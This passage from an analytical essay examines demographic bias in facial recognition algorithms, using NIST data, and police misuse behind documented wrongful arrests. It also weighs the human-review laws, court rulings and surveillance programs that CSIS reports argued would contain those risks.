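The effect on police searches also depends on how an agency runs them. If the software always returns 50 candidates, a search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 false ones, whatever that person's race. The NIST researchers call differences in the algorithm's false positive rate "immaterial" in that case and say that what matters is the human response. But similarity scores still determine which faces appear on the list, so a group whose members tend to score as similar to one another will probably supply more convincing look-alikes.

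### Training data, cameras and audits

In the May 2020 CSIS post, Crumpler wrote that training data appeared to be the most important factor in reducing bias. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group learns less about what distinguishes its members. The best evidence for this in the NIST study is that several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones. But the NIST researchers did not investigate causes and had no access to the developers' training data.

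Later evidence suggests that training data only partly explains bias. The Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced data failed to produce equal performance, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Balance is also hard to define. One dataset had equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame.

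Crumpler proposed that governments refuse to buy from any vendor that had not passed an audit, which would include checking its training data for bias. A regulator or accredited assessors would audit at least the systems used by police. Crumpler expected some vendors to resist because audits would be expensive and expose their work to outsiders. Crumpler also suggested that NIST oversee public, representative datasets for developers to use. The audit proposal addresses a real problem, since vendors rarely disclose their training data. But an audit that only counted faces by group could pass a biased algorithm, so it would also need to measure the algorithm's errors.

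The February 2021 CSIS report also proposes better cameras as a remedy. It cites a DHS assessment of 11 commercial systems in which skin reflectance predicted differences in accuracy better than self-reported race did. Good lighting and exposure should reduce misses among people with dark skin, but they would do much less to reduce false positives. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces and reports them even in pristine images. False positives also vary more across demographic groups than misses do, and they are the errors that can lead police to the wrong person.

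### Who is in the gallery

Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone could affect groups unequally. Crumpler gave the example of Black men, whose over-representation in mugshot databases would lead police to identify and track them more often.

Crumpler was describing correct identifications, but the same imbalance also produces more false ones. NIST notes that demographic effects grow in one-to-many searches when the gallery includes the affected group. Suppose software confuses two men of the same group once in ten million comparisons, and never confuses men of different groups. If a gallery holds 600,000 men from one group and 200,000 from another, a search for a man who is not in the gallery has about a 6% chance of a false positive if he belongs to the first group and about 2% if he belongs to the second. The first group faces three times the risk even though the software's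 error rate per comparison is the same for both. A more accurate algorithm would lower both figures without changing the ratio.

Police could reduce the imbalance by changing the gallery, for example by deleting mugshots of people who were never convicted. Searching driver's license photographs instead would make the gallery more representative but would also expose many more people to police searches.

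### Do critics confuse recognition with characterization?

The June 2021 CSIS primer and the September report both make this charge. NIST agrees about *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of gender classification that found an error rate of almost 35% for dark-skinned women and about 1% for white men. Grother and colleagues at NIST complained that people widely cited this study and a related one against face recognition, although neither had tested it.

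But the NIST researchers tested recognition itself in 2019, partly in response to those studies, so the correction does not remove the concern about bias. Not all critics make this mistake, as the primer by Buolamwini and colleagues shows.

### From "will disappear" to "can be addressed"

The forecast about bias changed from one CSIS paper to the next. In May 2020 Crumpler wrote that continued improvements would "slowly eliminate the existing biases of algorithms." In February 2021 the forecast was that the problem "will disappear." By June 2021 Crumpler and Lewis were more cautious, writing that the problem "can be addressed if sufficient attention is paid" to training and image quality.

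The February version treats equality as a by-product of progress, but according to the June version somebody has to work on it. This matters for policy because a legislature that believed the February version could wait for progress to bring equality.

Whether bias is shrinking depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose an algorithm produces 1 false positive per 100,000 comparisons for one group and 23 for another. A new version cuts both rates by 90 percent, to 0.1 and 2.3. The absolute difference has fallen from 22 to 2.2, but the second group's rate is still 23 times the first's. If operators then run ten times as many comparisons, the second group has as many false positives as before.

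*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the best case for looking at absolute differences in error rates. In NIST's 2019 data, one verification algorithm had 13 times as many false positives for American Indian women as for white men, but the rate for American Indian women was still barely more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different women. That risk is negligible for unlocking a phone, but a police search makes many comparisons at once. At the same threshold, searching a gallery of 10,000 American Indian women's mugshots for an American Indian woman who isn't in it would produce about one false match per search.

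### What the current data show

The Federation of American Scientists examined NIST results from March 2025 for the most accurate verification algorithms. Among the ten best, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was about 4.6 times the rate for men, and the rate for people over 65 was about 2.9 times that for people aged 20 to 35. The top algorithm produced a false positive in about one in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

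Four years after the February 2021 report, even the best software still showed relative differences between demographic groups. Absolute differences had shrunk as overall accuracy improved, which fits the National Academies' 2024 statement that demographic variations were "becoming smaller".

The Federation also followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their ratios for region, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios widened, and the other four companies had mixed results. Overall accuracy was rising throughout, so this is fairly strong evidence against the claim that bias disappears as technology improves. The results fit the June 2021 version of the claim much better, because some companies reduced the differences.

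NIST's tests may have given vendors too little reason to equalize false positive rates across demographic groups. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that a developer's main incentive in the evaluations was to reduce misses overall. They planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation that NIST's demographic results had since helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups.

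The same scientist said that in practice the company sees differences between racial groups of about 1.5-fold, far below 23-fold. The Federation gives no data for that figure, which comes from a private communication with someone who has a commercial interest in it. But there are good reasons to think that 23 overstates the difference in at least some uses. Photographs from different countries may differ in their cameras and lighting. If a visa photograph carries the wrong name, NIST may count a correct match as a false positive, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The extreme ratios for small groups, such as West African women over 65, are also noisy.

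The figure also does not transfer directly to American policing. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for race, and West Africans are not a sample of Black Americans. The ratios come from one-to-one comparisons, but some one-to-many algorithms use the rest of the gallery to reduce demographic differences, and several did so successfully in 2019. On the other hand, the photographs were high quality, and the Federation cites some evidence that demographic differences grow as images get worse. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance images, and no large collection of such images with known identities and demographic labels exists. The size of the difference is therefore unknown for the searches that worry critics most, which compare a blurry still with a police gallery.

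## Human review and legal safeguards in practice

A false match does little harm if someone catches it before police make an arrest. In the February 2021 CSIS report, Lewis and Crumpler wrote that US police use facial recognition only to generate leads, which officers must corroborate before arresting anyone. They quoted the New York Police Department as saying it had never arrested anyone "based solely on a positive facial recognition." They argued that better training and stricter procedures could therefore remove much of the risk of false arrest.

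### Three arrests in 10 million

Lewis and Crumpler knew of three people who were falsely arrested after a facial recognition search: Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and Michael Oliver and Robert Williams in Detroit. They compared these three arrests with the roughly 10 million that American police make each year, which suggests a rate of about one in three million.

The CSIS comparison sets three wrongful arrests against 10 million arrests, most of which involved no face search, so it doesn't measure how risky a search is. A useful measure would be the share of arrests following a face search that were wrongful, but nobody knows how many arrests follow a face search. If there were 5,000 in a year, three wrongful ones would be 6 in 10,000, or 2,000 times the rate that the CSIS comparison suggests. Even that rate would leave out mistakes that never became public.

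Many defendants probably never learn that police used facial recognition in their case. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records of more than 1,000 investigations, which reporters obtained from police departments in 15 states. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a witness, according to the part of the article reprinted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, but fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the search, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The arrests that didn't lead to convictions were not necessarily mistakes, since prosecutors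 drop cases for many reasons. But an innocent person who never learns of the search can't report the arrest as a facial recognition error.

Lewis and Crumpler fairly point out that witnesses also misidentify people when no software is involved, and that police make thousands of false arrests without a face search. A ban on facial recognition would not prevent those arrests, and might lead police to rely on witnesses more. The CSIS report gives no error rate for either method, though, so it can't show which is less accurate.

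Police also often combine face searches with photo lineups. A face search picks out people who look like the suspect. If police put one of them in a lineup with people who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose the lookalike, guilty or not. The witness then appears to confirm the match independently, although the software and the witness both responded to the same resemblance. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an article for the ACLU, Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

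### The rules on paper

The September 2021 CSIS report describes several laws that require people to check the software's results. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Trained people with the power to change a decision must oversee the system or be available to review the decision afterwards. In Utah, two employees must each agree that a candidate is a probable match before the police receive the result. Washington also bars police from treating a match alone as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Alabama, Hawaii and New York were considering similar bans in 2021.

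Requiring other evidence is a stronger safeguard than requiring another look at the photographs. A fingerprint or a phone record doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, whereas Utah's second reviewer sees the same blurry still as the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of false matches. Only 16% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but close to 40% would if the same lookalikes fooled both.

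### Why reviewers miss the software's errors

Research gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch most false matches. The software tends to fail on images that people also find difficult, and studies cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that people could not identify many of its errors. People are also worse at recognizing faces of races other than their own. In some experiments, combining a person's judgment with a more accurate algorithm's produced worse results than using the algorithm alone.

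Reviewers may also defer to the computer, a tendency known as automation bias. Lewis and Crumpler warned about this and proposed better training. Training should help with obvious misuse. In one case, a surveillance image was too poor to produce any results, so a detective who thought the suspect resembled the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. Training is less likely to help when the wrong person really looks like the suspect.

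### How many wrongful arrests are known

Public sources now identify at least 17 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false match. Yu and Wessler name 14. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives a total of 15 as of June 2026. It also describes a newly reported case in which the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a North Carolina resident, who spent three months in jail. Yu and Wessler do not list Jason Vernau, who was wrongfully arrested in Miami according to EFF, or Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Kentucky man whose lawsuit is ongoing.

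Other counts vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine cases as of March 2026. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributes a count of more than two dozen to lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida plaintiff. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, had announced 15 two days earlier, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

The counts differ partly because cases can take years to surface. The ACLU added an Oklahoma woman arrested in 2021 to its list only in 2026. Anonymous cases are also easy to count twice. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls a man wrongly arrested in Jacksonville "Nick", and he may be the North Carolina resident in the ACLU's account.

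Seventeen is a small number compared with the thousands of arrests that have followed face searches, but it is a minimum, and the secrecy around searches makes it impossible to say how much higher the true number is.

### The arrest of Kimberlee Williams

The Oklahoma woman was Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother who had never been to Maryland. The following account comes from the ACLU, which represents her.

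In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent an image from a security camera to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator gave police in the other two counties even less information, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. This made a single facial recognition search look like a lead backed by another police investigation.

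Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although social media posts tagged with her location would have placed her in Oklahoma. They never investigated the name on a fraudulent check from one of the incidents. When they applied for arrest warrants, they did not tell the court about the face search.

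In June 2021, Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identification, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The jail released her in December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home, and she lost her job because of the arrest.

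People reviewed this match several times, each time by comparing the same two faces. Utah's rule might have added two more reviewers who also saw a resemblance. A rule requiring evidence beyond appearance would have been more likely to protect her, if the detectives had followed it. A restriction on searches by police might not have applied, since it is unclear whether the person who ran this search worked for the police.

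In a similar case in 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, while she was babysitting. The warrant, from Fargo, North Dakota, was for bank fraud in a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and, unable to pay her bills, lost her home.

### Departments that had rules

The departments involved often had the policy that Lewis and Crumpler described, of using matches only as leads, but some of their officers did not follow it. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* found that at least 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence. In most of these cases police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025).

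Lewis and Crumpler noted that Detroit police had updated their policy after Robert Williams's arrest, which makes the city a direct test of the argument for better procedures. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. Surveillance footage showed that the carjacker was not pregnant.

Detroit tightened its rules in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar rule in state law. Searches in Detroit have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated OECD summary, *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's. This is encouraging, but such a large drop in searches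 would probably have prevented errors even without better corroboration.

The NYPD's experience shows why the Detroit settlement covers lineups. New York has a specialist unit that rejects unsuitable images and reviews candidates, and its rules treat a match as a lead. Officers still arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, after the victim picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. Because of the lineup, the department could say that it had not arrested him "based solely" on facial recognition.

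Police suspected Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers. A face search using a grainy surveillance image had returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee then chose his photograph from a lineup. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the detective did not tell the judge that the image was poor, that license plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time, or that Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's. An employee had also called the suspect a "regular", which would be unlikely for someone who lived five hours away.

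Jacksonville Beach police described the result as a 93% match, but that figure may have been a similarity score rather than a probability. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates the statewide search system, responded in Good Morning America's *Man sues law enforcement* that its results "are never 'matches'" and that only an officer who ignored its safeguards could be liable. But the safeguard was an instruction that the officer could ignore. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

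### The Kentucky ruling

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky gave the leads-only rule some legal force. Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, over a 2024 arrest for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI."

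The judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. That doctrine shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law, so without it a detective who skips corroboration could face personal liability. Kilmer had obtained a warrant, but the judge saw "good reason" to believe the court would have refused it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, no court has decided whether Osorio's account is true, and the decision doesn't bind judges elsewhere. It also doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. Police who show a witness a lineup that includes the software's candidate could argue that they have more than an uncorroborated match. Police in New York and Jacksonville Beach could argue the same.

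According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy already prohibited officers from relying on a match alone. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. The ruling requires little that such policies didn't already, but an officer who breaks one may now have to pay damages.

### Protesters and live cameras

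In the February 2021 CSIS report, Lewis and Crumpler called fears that facial recognition would lead the United States toward Chinese-style surveillance "unsupported by evidence". They argued that the country's laws, courts, federal structure and democratic culture would limit the technology. They also wrote that American police had used it only to identify people suspected of crimes, "never to passively monitor demonstrators."

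In the 2020 protest searches in Washington and Miami, police began with an alleged crime. One man was accused of punching an officer, and another person of throwing rocks at officers.

Baltimore's 2015 search for protesters with outstanding warrants was closer to screening a crowd than to investigating a crime, though it was not continuous monitoring. According to the CSIS report, police started from protesters' social media pictures and looked for grounds to arrest them. To find the protesters with warrants, they also had to check protesters without any.

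Police have since used live matching too. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had received alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which compared passersby with a watch list. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the story appeared. Local rules and a free press eventually limited the program, as Lewis and Crumpler would have predicted, but only after it had run for two years without the public's knowledge.

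### Mobile Fortify

Since 2025, federal immigration agents have used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify to photograph people on the street and search government databases for their identity and immigration status. According to a DHS document published by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead agents to detain or deport a citizen.

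In November 2025, Customs and Border Protection released a related app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law. The app disappeared from Google's app store the following month. If it had been widely adopted, thousands of local officers could have gained access to federal face searches.

DHS says Mobile Fortify is lawful, uses a high matching threshold, and searches only limited immigration datasets. A high threshold makes false matches rarer but doesn't address whether agents should be able to scan people they have no reason to suspect, or keep citizens' photographs for 15 years.

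A Border Patrol agent near Minneapolis also allegedly told a legal observer, who was there to watch agents work, that facial recognition had identified her on January 10, 2026, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The government reportedly revoked her membership in Global Entry, a program for faster border checks, three days later. The timing does not prove that the scan caused the revocation. If the allegation is true, this is the kind of use that Lewis and Crumpler wanted to prevent when they recommended a national version of Washington State's rule against using facial recognition to record how people exercise their First Amendment rights.

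The comparison with China still overstates what is happening, because none of this amounts to tracking the whole population. But the "existing safeguards" in the CSIS report have not stopped agents from scanning people in the street without their consent, and the federal structure that Lewis and Crumpler relied on offers little protection against federal agents.

### Broken rules or missing rules

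EFF sees the Post's investigation as another reason for a ban, while Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames the officers who ignored the requirement for corroboration. Most of the rules that officers broke were department policies, and Lewis and Crumpler could add that Congress never passed the national rules they asked for, including human review, corroboration and notice to defendants.

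The known wrongful arrests do not show that binding laws fail, because the ACLU's June 2026 list of states with such cases includes neither Washington nor Utah, both of which had passed human-review laws by 2021. Their absence is only weak evidence that the laws work, since most other states are also missing from the list and police rarely disclose searches. The arrests in Detroit and New York do show that telling officers to treat a match as a lead is not enough, so a national law that only repeated that instruction would probably have changed little.

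Rules with consequences for breaking them would better test the case against a ban. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that courts could exclude evidence when police break required procedures, and that police could be made to disclose when a face search contributed to an arrest. Disclosure in the warrant application would have helped in several of these cases, because the judge could have asked what other evidence the police had.
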